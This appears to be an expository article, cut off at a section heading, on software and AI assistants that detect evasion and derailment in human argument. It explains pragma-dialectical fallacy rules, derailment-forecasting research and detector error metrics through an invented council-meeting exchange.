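# AI assistants that detect evasion and derailment in human argument

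## What it means to evade or derail an argument

Evasion and derailment are two ways a participant can stop an argument from settling the disagreement that started it. An evasive reply avoids the other person's question or avoids defending the speaker's own claim. Derailment takes the discussion away from settling the disagreement by weighing the reasons on each side. Philosophers have catalogued such moves for centuries, mostly as fallacies. Since about 2018, researchers in language technology have built software that looks for some of them in written conversation. An AI assistant that uses such software can warn someone about a draft reply or point out to readers that a politician has not answered a question.

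The invented exchange below shows how the moves differ. A council plans to close a shopping street to cars, and a resident questions the councillor in charge.

1. The councillor opens: "Closing Alder Street to cars will make the walk to school safer, and it won't hurt the shops."
2. The resident asks, "Has the council counted how many of the shops' customers come by car?"
3. "Thank you, that's such an important question," the councillor replies. "We care deeply about local businesses, and we've been listening to traders all year."
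4. "That's not an answer," the resident says, "and I'm sick of being thanked for asking. Did anybody count the customers, yes or no?"
5. The councillor turns to the resident's own record: "What about your residents' association? You shut the same street for your summer fair, and I don't remember anyone counting customers then."
6. "That was one Saturday," the resident answers. "This is permanent, and you've told everyone the shops won't suffer. What are you basing that on?"
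7. "With respect, nobody has shown me that they will suffer," says the councillor. "Until you can prove it, I see no reason to doubt what I said."
8. The resident gives up on the shops: "You've never run so much as a market stall. You only want your name on a plaque."

The councillor's claim that the closure won't hurt the shops is a standpoint, meaning a claim that a party has put forward and may have to defend. In turn 2, the resident questions the claim and sets the question under discussion, which is the question both speakers take the conversation to be answering at that point. Turn 3 sounds like a reply because it is courteous and concerns the shops, but it gives the resident no new information about the count.

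*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), the report of a competition for software that classifies politicians' answers, defines evasion as deliberately avoiding a direct response "while preserving conversational legitimacy". Turn 3 fits this definition well, except perhaps for "deliberately". The councillor may have misheard the question or may not know the answer, and a transcript seldom shows the reason. It is safer to call the reply evasive without assuming a motive. Thomas and colleagues also explain why a fallacy detector would miss a turn like this one. It needs an argument to assess, and the councillor has not offered one.

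Turn 5 is whataboutism, which responds to a criticism by pointing to another wrong instead of answering it. The labelling scheme in *ExTax* (2026), a system for detecting disinformation, groups whataboutism with the red herring (bringing in an irrelevant issue) and the straw man (refuting a distorted version of what the opponent argued). Turn 5 makes a fair point about consistency if the association demands a count from others and never makes one itself, but it gives the resident no information about whether the council counted.

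In turn 7 the councillor shifts the burden of proof, the duty to defend a standpoint when someone questions it. The councillor made the claim about the shops and so must give reasons for it, and the resident does not have to prove the opposite. Turn 8 is a personal attack and no longer addresses the street. Both moves are fallacies in pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation, because each breaks one of the theory's ten rules for an ideal exchange, called a critical discussion.

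Evasion and derailment often occur together, but not always. If the councillor had said in turn 3, "I don't have that figure and I won't guess," the resident would have had no answer, but the argument could have continued with the missing figure openly acknowledged. Turn 8 derails the argument without evading anything, because the resident was not obliged to give the proof demanded in turn 7.

### Leaving the issue and turning hostile

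Researchers use "derailment" for two different events, one of which is leaving the issue. In *Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse*, Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts (2025) took 1,684 pairs of messages from the comment sections of 50 YouTube videos and rated each reply against the comment before it, from 1 (fully keeps to the topic) to 5 (fully derailed). They distinguish between keeping to a topic, drifting from it by natural steps, and shifting abruptly. In one of their examples of an abrupt shift, a person with a detached retina hopes to have it fixed some day, and the reply urges people to vote for leaders who will reform the medical system. Their follow-up, *Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation* (2026), describes derailing messages as attempts to force the conversation from one topic onto another, but acknowledges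 that some are benign.

However, topic is only a rough guide to the issue, because a reply can stay on topic and still leave the issue. Turn 3 does this, and it would probably get a low derailment rating on the YouTube scale because it is about shops and traders, which the resident asked about.

The other event is a discussion turning hostile. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) started this line of research by studying discussions in which civil participants begin to attack each other, which it called derailment "from within". Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) use the term in the same sense in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, where forecasting "conversational derailment" means predicting whether a conversation will end in a personal attack. Under this definition, a friendly discussion that drifted from parking to football would not have derailed.

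Some datasets start from a mix of hostile and off-topic threads. GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, lets project maintainers lock a thread and give a reason. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) draws its toxic GitHub conversations mainly from threads that moderators locked as "too heated", "spam" or "off-topic". A further check for toxic comments then narrows the pool to hostile conversations. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) marks a "derailment point", where a GitHub discussion stops being productive and takes a negative turn, and separately marks the first toxic comment, which came a median of three comments later. Of the 198 toxic threads examined, 34 had no derailment point, and the toxicity came without warning.

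It helps to call the descent into personal attack "hostile breakdown" and to keep "derailment" for moves that take a discussion away from the merits. The two are close to independent in the street exchange. The councillor is polite throughout but derails the argument in turns 3, 5 and 7. The resident's turn 4 is the rudest thing anyone says before turn 8, but it also does the most to keep the argument on its question, because the resident names the failure and asks again in a form that allows a one-word answer. The resident is complaining about what the councillor has just done, not attacking the councillor's character.

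Real disputes clearly show the same mixture of anger and substance, sometimes within a sentence. *How to disagree well* (De Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022) labelled the tactics in 213 disputes between Wikipedia editors, with separate labels for insults, attacks on credibility and "attempted derailing / off-topic comments". *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024) describes that last category as comments that are still argumentative but take focus away from the main topic. Attacks on credibility appeared with a counterargument 119 times, more often than they appeared alone. Half of the disputes recovered after an attack, meaning that somebody later offered at least a counterargument and the attacks stopped. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the credibility label covers attacks on an argument as well as on a person, and a single annotator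 did the main labelling.

Polite comments can also derail an argument. Imran and colleagues found derailment points in comments with conspicuously polite phrasing, such as "I'm terribly sorry, but". Puschmann (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, measured civility and rationality separately in 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. Public speakers were mostly civil and rational. Other users were uncivil more often, but they also engaged more with one another.

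### From a transcript to an action

An assistant that looks for any of these moves must follow roughly the same steps. It takes in a transcript, rebuilds the context of each turn, applies a rule to produce a score, and raises a flag if the score reaches a threshold. The flag then leads to some action. The detector is the part that decides whether a move breaks a rule.

The transcript may come from a recording or a web page. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes ConvoWizard, a browser extension for ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. The extension reads the thread and the user's unfinished reply and sends them to a server for scoring.

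Context matters because turn 3 is blameless when read alone. Only turn 2 makes it an evasion. Thomas and colleagues gave their human labellers the full interview beside each separate question and answer, and planted 31 doctored pairs to check that the labellers really consulted it. Software often has less to go on. The speech-acts study cuts every GitHub thread to its ten most recent comments, since some run to 120. Ten comments would hold the whole argument about Alder Street, but in a long thread the cut could remove the very question that a late reply is dodging. (That study forecasts hostility, for which the latest comments may well be enough.)

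The rule can be a written instruction to a language model or implicit in examples that people have labelled. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting hostile breakdown, takes its ChangeMyView labels from comments that moderators deleted under the forum's rule against rudeness. A model trained on those labels learns what the moderators deleted, which may be narrower or wider than the written rule.

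The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. In the system that Kim and colleagues build on, a language model has to say whether the conversation will derail, and the software turns the model's relative preference for "Yes" over "No" into a probability. It repeats this after every comment. With u₁ to uₖ for the comments so far and T for the threshold, the standard rule is to flag the conversation as soon as

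P(derailment | u₁, …, uₖ) > T.

Imran and colleagues set the threshold T at 0.3, so their system can flag a thread it rates as more likely to stay calm than to turn toxic. A lower threshold catches more threads that turn toxic but also accuses more innocent people. No value is neutral, and someone has to choose one. The detector's controller is whoever sets its rules, training labels, threshold and display.

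A flag is the detector's positive verdict, whether or not anyone sees it. What happens next depends on whom the tool serves. If the detector flagged turn 3, a tool for writers would show the councillor the flag before the reply was posted, when the councillor could still add the number. ConvoWizard also warns writers before they post, but about rising tension rather than unanswered questions. A tool for readers would show the flag beside the published reply. *AI tools for collective epistemics*, a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, includes "rhetoric highlighting", which would mark persuasive but misleading sentences for readers or writers.

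Heitmayer (2026), in *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, analysed 32 interviews with Reddit moderators and found that they prioritise excluding people who act in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refuse to repair a breach of norms. They use measures such as warnings and temporary bans. For moderators, a single dodge in turn 3 would matter less than repeated dodges in turns 3, 5 and 7. A tool for the whole group might instead show everyone in the meeting a list of unanswered questions without identifying who left them unanswered.

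### How to count a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 replies from council meetings that careful human labellers have already marked as evasive or not. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evasive replies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Straight replies | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All replies | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent replies that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 80 of 170, or 47 per cent, so more than half of the people flagged for evasion gave a straight reply. Overall accuracy is misleading here. The detector classifies 890 of the 1,000 replies correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly.

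The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. For the evasive replies it is 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80), or about 0.59. The same formula gives 0.94 for the straight replies. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, here 0.76. It weights every category equally, however rare, so a system cannot score well by getting only the common ones right.

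The labels need checking, since people disagree about what counts as an evasion. Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If the columns of the table recorded a second person's verdicts instead of the detector's, the two people would agree on 89 per cent of the replies. If each had given the same number of each verdict at random, they would have agreed on 76.4 per cent. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance, which here is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.53. Thomas and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers, and on their scale 0.53 is "moderate" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect". Two of the researchers on the GitHub study reached 0.78 when they judged which comments were toxic.

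Whether a flag counts as correct can depend on whether the scoring is done by turn or by conversation. Kim and colleagues score whole conversations. A conversation is a true positive if it is flagged at any point before a personal attack, and a false positive if it stays calm but is flagged even once. A hostility forecaster that flagged turn 4 of the street exchange would therefore get full credit, because turn 8 is an attack, while an evasion detector that flagged turn 4 would be wrong.

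Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real violations, which is 10 per cent in the table. On 500 evasive and 500 straight replies, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would make 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, a precision of 89 per cent. In a forum where only 10 replies in 1,000 are evasive, it would make 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, a precision of about 7 per cent. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* pairs each conversation that breaks down with a similar one that does not, so its base rate is 50 per cent by design. This allows a fair comparison between models, but precision on such a test is a poor guide to precision in a forum where most conversations stay civil.

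Base rates of evasion also differ between settings. Politicians in televised interviews explicitly answer only 39 to 46 per cent of questions, compared with 70 to 89 per cent for other interviewees, according to 2003 research that Thomas and colleagues cite. Some of the remaining replies are indirect answers rather than evasions. Even so, other things being equal, a flag for evasion is more likely to be correct on a politician's reply than on another interviewee's.

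## The rules of reasonable discussion and how they are broken

A critic who calls turn 7 of the Alder Street exchange a fallacy needs a standard that the councillor failed to meet. For much of the twentieth century, logic textbooks supplied a list of named fallacies, such as "ad hominem" for an attack on the person, and defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not. The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin attacked this "standard treatment" in *Fallacies* (1970) as debased, worn-out, dogmatic and unconnected to modern logic. The definition doesn't fit everything on the list, since textbooks count the loaded question as a fallacy, but a question isn't an argument. More than fifty years later, *Textbook treatments of fallacies* examined whether six introductory textbooks, each with at least ten editions, had improved on what Hamblin described, and concluded "not much".

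Hamblin's own approach was to treat argument as a dialogue with rules and to keep a record of each speaker's commitments, which are the statements the speaker has made or conceded and not taken back. The record is public, so it doesn't include private beliefs. After turn 1, the councillor's record contains the claims that the closure will make the walk to school safer and that it won't hurt the shops. The resident's record contains neither these claims nor their denials, because questioning a claim doesn't commit anyone to its opposite. The demand for proof in turn 7 is therefore about a claim that is on nobody's record.

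The British philosopher Paul Grice gave a broader account in "Logic and Conversation" (1975), which covers cooperative talk of every kind. Grice's principle is that people expect each other to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. More specific maxims fall into four groups:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
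- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Turn 3 is on topic and may well be true, but it falls short on quantity. Grice distinguished several ways of falling short. A speaker can violate a maxim quietly, which may mislead people, opt out openly by saying "I can't discuss that", or break a maxim so blatantly that listeners look for an unstated meaning. Two maxims can also clash. In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The reply is too vague to be useful, but a more precise one would have been a guess. A councillor who says "I don't have that figure and I won't guess" faces the same clash and is open about it.

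Grice's maxims explain why turn 3 disappoints the resident, but they don't settle who has to prove what when two people disagree. The theory of argument needs its own rules for that.

### Kinds of dialogue and the shifts between them

A speaker's obligations to the other party depend on the kind of conversation they are having. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* lists these six and a later addition, discovery.

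| Type | Starts from | Goal of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | Prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Discovery | Facts that need explaining | Choose the best hypothesis to test |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | Reach a settlement both sides can live with |
| Information-seeking | A lack of information | Exchange information |
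| Deliberation | A practical choice | Decide on the best course of action |
| Eristic (a quarrel) | A personal conflict | Reveal the deeper basis of the conflict |

In a persuasion dialogue, Walton explains, participants present only the information that helps their own case, but in a deliberation they must be willing to share what they know. If the Alder Street meeting is a debate, the councillor may leave out an awkward customer count until someone asks for it, but if it is a consultation about what to do with the street, the councillor should have mentioned the count at the start.

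Conversations also change type, and some of these shifts are helpful. Two people deciding how to hang a picture may start to negotiate over who fetches the hammer and who finds a nail. That negotiation serves the original decision, so Walton and Krabbe call it embedded. But when pay talks between a union and management turn into a quarrel, the shift is illicit because the quarrel blocks the talks. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1993) uses such shifts to explain several traditional fallacies, including ad hominem attacks and loaded questions.

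Žagar (2018), in *Between fallacies and more fallacies?*, sets out the test for an illicit shift. The critic identifies the original kind of dialogue and the new one, then checks whether the new one supports the goals of the original, or at least leaves room for them, and whether both parties agreed to the change or one forced it. The shift in turn 2 is legitimate, because asking for information about customers helps to test the claim about shops. In turn 8, the resident starts a quarrel without the other party's agreement and drops the question of the shops, so that shift is illicit.

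The test's reliability depends on how well the critic identifies the original type of dialogue. Walton treats the types as ideal models that real conversations need not match exactly. A public meeting about a street, for example, is plausibly persuasion, deliberation and negotiation at once.

### The four stages and ten rules of a critical discussion

Pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, starts from the critical discussion, in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. The 1984 version had seventeen rules for such a discussion, which van Eemeren and Grootendorst later recast as ten (*The Rabbit In The Hat*, 2002). A fallacy is any move by either party, at any stage, that breaks one of the rules and so hinders the resolution.

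van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, describe four stages. In the confrontation stage, the difference of opinion comes into the open. In the opening stage, the parties establish their starting points, including the facts they share and who must defend what. In the argumentation stage, one party defends the standpoint against doubt or criticism. In the concluding stage, the parties determine how far they have resolved the difference. Real arguments skip stages and run them together, so an analyst has to work out which stage a given turn belongs to.

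The rules, in paraphrase, are these:

1. **Freedom.** Neither party may stop the other from putting forward a standpoint or questioning one.
2. **Obligation to defend.** A party who puts forward a standpoint may not refuse to defend it on request.
3. **Standpoint.** An attack must address a standpoint that the other party really put forward.
4. **Relevance.** A defence must consist of arguments, and they must bear on the standpoint.
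5. **Unexpressed premises.** Parties may not disown what their arguments leave unsaid, or invent unsaid premises for the other side.
6. **Starting points.** Nobody may falsely present something as agreed, or deny what the parties did agree.
7. **Validity.** Reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid.
8. **Argument schemes.** Other reasoning must use a suitable argument scheme (a common pattern, such as appeal to authority) and use it correctly.
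9. **Concluding.** A party whose defence was inconclusive may not go on maintaining the standpoint, and a party who has met a conclusive defence may not go on doubting it.
10. **Language use.** Parties must speak clearly and may not deliberately misread each other.

Applied to the street exchange, they give the following verdicts.

| Turn | Move | Verdict |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The councillor makes two claims | Keeps the rules |
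| 2 | The resident questions one of them | Keeps the rules, using the freedom in Rule 1 |
| 3 | The councillor gives thanks and reassurance | Breaks Rule 2 or Rule 4, if turn 2 asked for a defence |
| 4 | The resident objects and asks again | Keeps the rules |
| 5 | The councillor brings up the summer fair | Breaks Rule 1, if it denies the resident's right to ask |
| 6 | The resident answers and asks for grounds | Keeps the rules, invoking Rule 2 |
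| 7 | The councillor demands proof of the opposite | Breaks Rule 2, and arguably Rule 9 |
| 8 | The resident attacks the councillor's character and motives | Breaks Rule 1 |

Turn 3 is the hardest to label because none of the ten rules requires a party to answer every question. Rule 2 applies only when someone asks for a defence of a standpoint. If turn 2 is a polite way of asking "How do you know?", then the councillor has either refused to defend the claim (Rule 2) or offered good intentions in place of an argument (Rule 4). If turn 2 is a plain request for a fact, turn 3 violates Grice's maxim of quantity but is not a fallacy. Turn 6 removes the doubt because it is a direct request for the basis of the claim.

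Turn 7 may break two rules. Shifting the burden of proof breaks Rule 2. In saying "I see no reason to doubt what I said", the speaker also treats a lack of proof for the opposite as settling the matter. Textbooks call this an argument from ignorance, and pragma-dialectics places it under Rule 9.

A single traditional name often covers violations of several rules. Van Eemeren and Garssen show that the fallacious appeal to authority is three fallacies. "You can take it from me" offers a personal guarantee in place of a defence and breaks Rule 2. Parading one's own qualities as if they were an argument breaks Rule 4, and citing someone who isn't an expert in the field breaks Rule 8. A detector with a single "appeal to authority" label would not distinguish these, although each needs a different repair. The rules also identify fallacies that had no traditional name, such as making a standpoint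 immune to criticism. If the councillor said that any well-run shop would survive the closure, no shop that failed could count against the claim, because the councillor could say that it was badly run.

Hahn and Oaksford, two psychologists whose 2007 argument Walton discusses, object to Rule 2. They see why a party's main thesis should carry a burden of proof but ask why every smaller claim should. Someone who ignores a challenge risks failing to persuade, but they regard that risk as external to the dialogue. Walton grants that they have a point, but answers that the rule is useful when there is an audience. Listeners can judge the two sides better if each responds to challenges, and they will wonder why someone made a claim and then couldn't defend it. On this view, the obligation to respond is strongest in public argument, where people other than the questioner are also waiting for an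 answer.

Another objection concerns the aim of the whole theory. *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* (2006) calls it "consensualistic", because it makes the elimination of a difference of opinion the aim of argument, and examines what it offers people who want true or justified beliefs. If the councillor and the resident both accepted a botched customer count as a starting point, they could follow all ten rules to a false conclusion. Pragma-dialecticians reply that theirs is a procedure for critical testing and doesn't compete with theories of knowledge. The reply is fair, but it means that a detector built on these rules could help people to argue well without checking whether their shared facts are right. (Critics have also objected that the rules favour some speakers over others.)

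### Whether ordinary people share the rules

A theorist's rules would be a poor basis for public software if the public didn't recognise them. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels tested whether people do in a project called "Conceptions of Reasonableness", which ran from 1996 to 2008. Because the rules are abstract, participants judged examples rather than the rules themselves. They read short dialogues between two speakers and rated one contribution on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very reasonable). The dialogues had domestic, political or scientific settings and covered 24 types of fallacy. For comparison, participants also rated contributions that resembled fallacies but broke no rule. The researchers replicated some of the studies, with respondents from the Netherlands, the UK, Germany, Spain and Indonesia.

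van Eemeren and Garssen report the average scores, of which these are a selection.

| Move | Fallacious version | Fair counterpart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Shifting the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Argument from ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Making a standpoint immune to criticism | 2.68 | 4.67 |
| Abusive personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
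| Indirect threat | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Attack on the speaker's motives | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| Tu quoque ("you too") | 4.45 | 5.29 |

Participants rated every fallacy but one below the neutral point and rated the fair counterparts as reasonable. This is good evidence that the rules reflect judgments shared beyond a few theorists in Amsterdam. The councillor's demand in turn 7 belongs to one of the types participants rejected most strongly.

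The exception is tu quoque, which dismisses what people say because it doesn't fit with what they have said or done before. Turn 5 is an example, and so is much whataboutism. Participants gave it an average rating of 4.45, which is slightly reasonable but still lower than the rating for its fair counterpart. This is probably because pointing out an inconsistency is often a good move. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2003), in *More about Fallacies as Derailments of Strategic Maneuvering*, call it "perfectly sound" in the right conditions, and the maxim "practise what you preach" shows that many people expect words and deeds to match.

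Their paper also sets out when an inconsistency counts. It must fall within a single critical discussion, even if that discussion took place over several days. The difference of opinion, the rules of discussion, the shared facts (apart from the one in dispute) and the role of the person accused must all stay the same. They wrote these conditions for a narrower case, in which one party rejects a proposed starting point, but the conditions also help with turn 5. The argument over the summer fair concerned a closure on one Saturday, which the residents' association was proposing, whereas here the resident is questioning someone else's proposal. The resident points out the difference in duration in turn 6: "That was one Saturday. This is permanent."

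If an assistant flags every "what about you?", many of the people who read its flags will disagree, and sometimes they will be right.

The experiments are a limited guide for building detectors. They covered violations of only four of the ten rules: freedom, obligation to defend, argument schemes and concluding. They did not cover distorting an opponent's standpoint (Rule 3) or irrelevant argument (Rule 4), and a detector of derailment would need to recognize both. The researchers also wrote clear-cut examples without loaded content, and people who agree about an invented dialogue may disagree when judging a politician they support.

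### Why fair and foul moves can look the same

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's theory of strategic manoeuvring offers an explanation of why fallacies work even though people reject them so consistently. People in an argument want to win it and also want to be reasonable, or at least to seem so. *Strategic Maneuvering* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2006) uses the term for the effort to reconcile these two aims. Speakers do this through the points they choose to raise, how they adapt them to the audience, and how they word them. None of this is wrong in itself, and the councillor is free to open with children's safety because parents are in the room. The manoeuvring "derails" when the wish to win takes over and the speaker breaks a rule.

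On this account, a fallacy is a legitimate kind of move made in a way that breaks a rule, so it resembles the legitimate kind. Pragma-dialecticians use "personal attack" as the neutral term and "argumentum ad hominem" for a personal attack that breaks a rule. The wording alone may not show which it is. "You've never run so much as a market stall" breaks Rule 1 in turn 8, but it would have been fair criticism if the councillor had said "Trust me, I know retail" just before it. Listeners also tend to presume that a speaker who offers reasons is being reasonable, which makes bad moves somewhat harder to notice.

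Arguments lie on a continuum from clearly sound to clearly fallacious. Van Eemeren and Garssen stress that some cases fall in the middle even when everyone understands them perfectly. Some disagreement between careful labellers of training data therefore reflects the cases themselves, and better instructions won't remove it.

Standards also vary with the setting. A lawyer in court can properly complete an argument by citing the relevant legal code, but the same citation may settle nothing in a public debate about whether the law is just. In 1999, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that tu quoque, the defence that the other side did the same, does not apply in humanitarian law, because the obligations there are not reciprocal. According to van Eemeren and Houtlosser, the judges still left room for evidence of events elsewhere if it rebutted an allegation or explained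 the behaviour of the accused, but not if it was offered as an excuse.

Finally, speakers disguise violations. For example, an abusive personal attack can look like legitimate criticism when its target is falsely posing as an expert. Van Eemeren and Garssen describe a series of experiments on disguised violations, including two in which participants judged abusive attacks substantially less unreasonable when they appeared as responses to someone parading as an authority.

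Threats resemble advice, so a speaker can also disguise a threat as a warning about something outside the speaker's control. Suppose the councillor told the resident, "I'd think carefully about this campaign. Associations that make enemies tend to lose their permit for the summer fair." This may be useful advice if the councillor has no say over permits, but if the councillor signs them, it is a threat that breaks Rule 1. In the experiments, people were more inclined to accept a threat as reasonable when they could also read it as advice.

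Another experiment used ambiguous wording to disguise an argument from consequences, which infers that something is true because believing it would be welcome. A phrase such as "should be regarded as" can mean that a claim is true or that people would do well to treat it as true. The disguise again made the fallacy seem less unreasonable. Together these findings suggest that software will do best on obvious fallacies, which people need the least help to spot. Some theorists doubt that clear-cut fallacies are common in real argument.

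### When refusing to answer is legitimate

Several kinds of refusal to answer follow the rules, but a detector that checks only for a missing answer will flag them all. The classic case is refusing to answer a loaded question, such as Walton's example, "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" Both "yes" and "no" admit to cheating, so an innocent person has to reject the question. The councillor would face the same problem if the resident asked, "When did you decide to ignore the traders?" A reply such as "We never did" gives no date, but it is the right response if the traders had a hearing.

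Whether a question is loaded depends on its context as well as its wording. *Fallacies And Context-Dependence* (2006) explains that a question is fallacious in this way when it presupposes something that the context hasn't established. Walton's question is fair if the person being asked admitted tax fraud a minute earlier, and refusing to answer it would then be evasive.

People may also decline a starting point. If the resident said, "Let's take it as given that half the customers drive," the councillor could refuse. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser note that the rules don't require an explanation, but they add that giving one is usually wise, since others see little use in arguing with someone who won't accept any common ground.

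People also don't have to defend claims they never made. The resident's best answer to turn 7 would have been to refuse, saying, "I didn't say the shops will suffer. I asked how you know they won't." A simple detector might mark that reply as a dodge, because the councillor asked for proof and the resident gave none.

A speaker can also properly meet a challenge by withdrawing the claim. A councillor who says "I take back what I said about the shops" has not given a figure, but is no longer committed to the claim and so no longer has to defend it. This moves the discussion forward, perhaps more than the figure would have.

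Confidential evidence makes the case harder. Suppose the council counted the customers but agreed with the shops not to publish the numbers. The councillor can say so, which Grice would call opting out. That excuses withholding the figure, but it doesn't meet the burden of proof. The resident still hasn't seen any evidence and may keep doubting the claim, and under Rule 9 the councillor can't treat it as established. A tool that distinguishes "declined to answer" from "has not supported the claim" could report both facts without accusing the councillor of bad conduct.

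### A charge of fallacy needs its own defence

When the resident says "That's not an answer" in turn 4, the subject changes from the shops to the discussion itself. Theorists call a dialogue about a dialogue a metadialogue, a term that *Metadialogues And Meta-Arguments* (2006) takes from Krabbe. A flag that a user can see changes the subject in the same way.

Krabbe, in *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*, explains what a charge of fallacy involves. In his example, Wilma argues that a department should appoint Jill over Jack because it has so few women on its staff. Bruce can accept the argument, question the figures, ask for further reasons, or reply that Jack is better qualified. He can also say that Wilma had no right to use the argument at all. Only this last reply is a charge of fallacy, and Krabbe compares it to a lawsuit in which Wilma is the accused. Bruce then has the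 burden of proving that her argument violates the rules of the dialogue. Showing that it is weak isn't enough, since a weak argument may be a blunder that breaks no rule.

Suppose the charge is that Wilma's conclusion doesn't follow from her reasons. The dispute then runs as follows:

1. Wilma asks why her argument is inadmissible, and Bruce must name the fallacy. The name has to come down to some broken rule.
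2. Wilma may reply that she never claimed strict proof. That clears her at once, although she may have to restate her conclusion with "probably".
3. Otherwise she can simply ask why the argument is invalid. She doesn't have to prove her innocence. Bruce has to convince her, for instance by describing a possible situation in which her reasons would be true and her conclusion false.
4. If he succeeds, she can still ask him to show that the rules forbid this particular kind of invalidity.

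If Bruce proves all this, Wilma retracts the argument. If he fails, Krabbe writes, he pays the costs of the procedure. Krabbe answers the question in the title by saying that we can pin an opponent down, "but only if she lets us", because at some point the accused has to stop quibbling.

Two people can also accept the same rule and disagree about what it requires. In *‘You’re Being Unreasonable’*, Richardson and Atkin (2006) imagine Ludwig telling Bert that the river through Cambridge is the Cam, which he learned from his father, who studied there. Bert asks whether the father studied the science of rivers, and Ludwig protests that Bert is being unreasonable. Both believe that an authority must be suitable, but they disagree about how much expertise a person needs to name a local river, and they have to settle that before they can return to the original question. Richardson and Atkin think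 some rules, such as the rule of relevance, leave more room for these disputes than others. This is a problem for any system that detects derailment, because much of its work consists of judging relevance.

Based on Krabbe's procedure, a useful flag for turn 7 might read: "You said in turn 1 that the shops won't suffer. In turn 6 the resident asked for your grounds. The resident hasn't claimed the opposite." The councillor could dispute any of the three statements. If the flag were only the label "burden-shifting", the councillor would have to guess the reasons for the charge before answering it. Software also faces no penalty when a charge fails, so unless the controller provides some remedy, the harm from a false charge falls on the person wrongly accused.

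### What a detector has to know beyond the words

The verdicts on Alder Street depend on a lot of information outside the flagged sentences. The verdict on turn 7 depends on the record of commitments, because "Until you can prove it" would be a fair demand if the resident had earlier claimed that the closure would ruin the shops. The record has to go back to turn 1 and include anything either party has since withdrawn.

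A detector also needs information about what the parties accept, because that determines whether a question is loaded and whether someone is falsely denying a starting point (Rule 6). Much of this common ground goes unsaid. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser observe that people in informal arguments usually assume, rightly or wrongly, that the other side agrees with their starting points. When these go unstated, the transcript gives no direct evidence of what the parties share, so the detector has to estimate it.

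Some of the missing information concerns the setting, which determines what counts as a violation. Withholding a customer count is acceptable advocacy in a debate but a failure in a consultation, and a court has procedures that a comment thread lacks. A single detector for all these settings would need separate criteria for each, or it would apply the standards of one to the others.

Other judgments depend on facts about the world. Telling the threat from the advice requires knowing who signs the permits. Judging an appeal to authority requires knowing whether the authority is an expert in the field and whether the speaker has quoted the source correctly. Skill with language can't supply these facts if nobody has stated them, although a system that can search public records might find some.

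*Fallacies And Context-Dependence* treats every verdict as provisional because so much depends on context, and more information may complete a verdict or show that it was wrong. The paper still defends fixed rules, because without them critics would have no common measure for comparing one appeal to authority with another. Only the interpretation of a move changes from case to case, and analysts should settle that before they judge the move.

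Human analysts do this by rewriting the exchange. They add what speakers left implicit, rephrase unclear moves, reorder them and drop what is irrelevant to the dispute. When the evidence doesn't settle what a speaker meant, pragma-dialecticians choose the reading that best serves a critical discussion, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser admit that such choices "remain, in fact, arbitrary". On a charitable reading, turn 3 is a clumsy attempt at a defence: the council has been listening to traders all year, and the traders aren't worried. An analyst with only a transcript has to choose between that reading and an evasion, but an assistant present during the argument can ask the councillor whether the traders said anything about losing customers.

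## Detecting that a question was not answered

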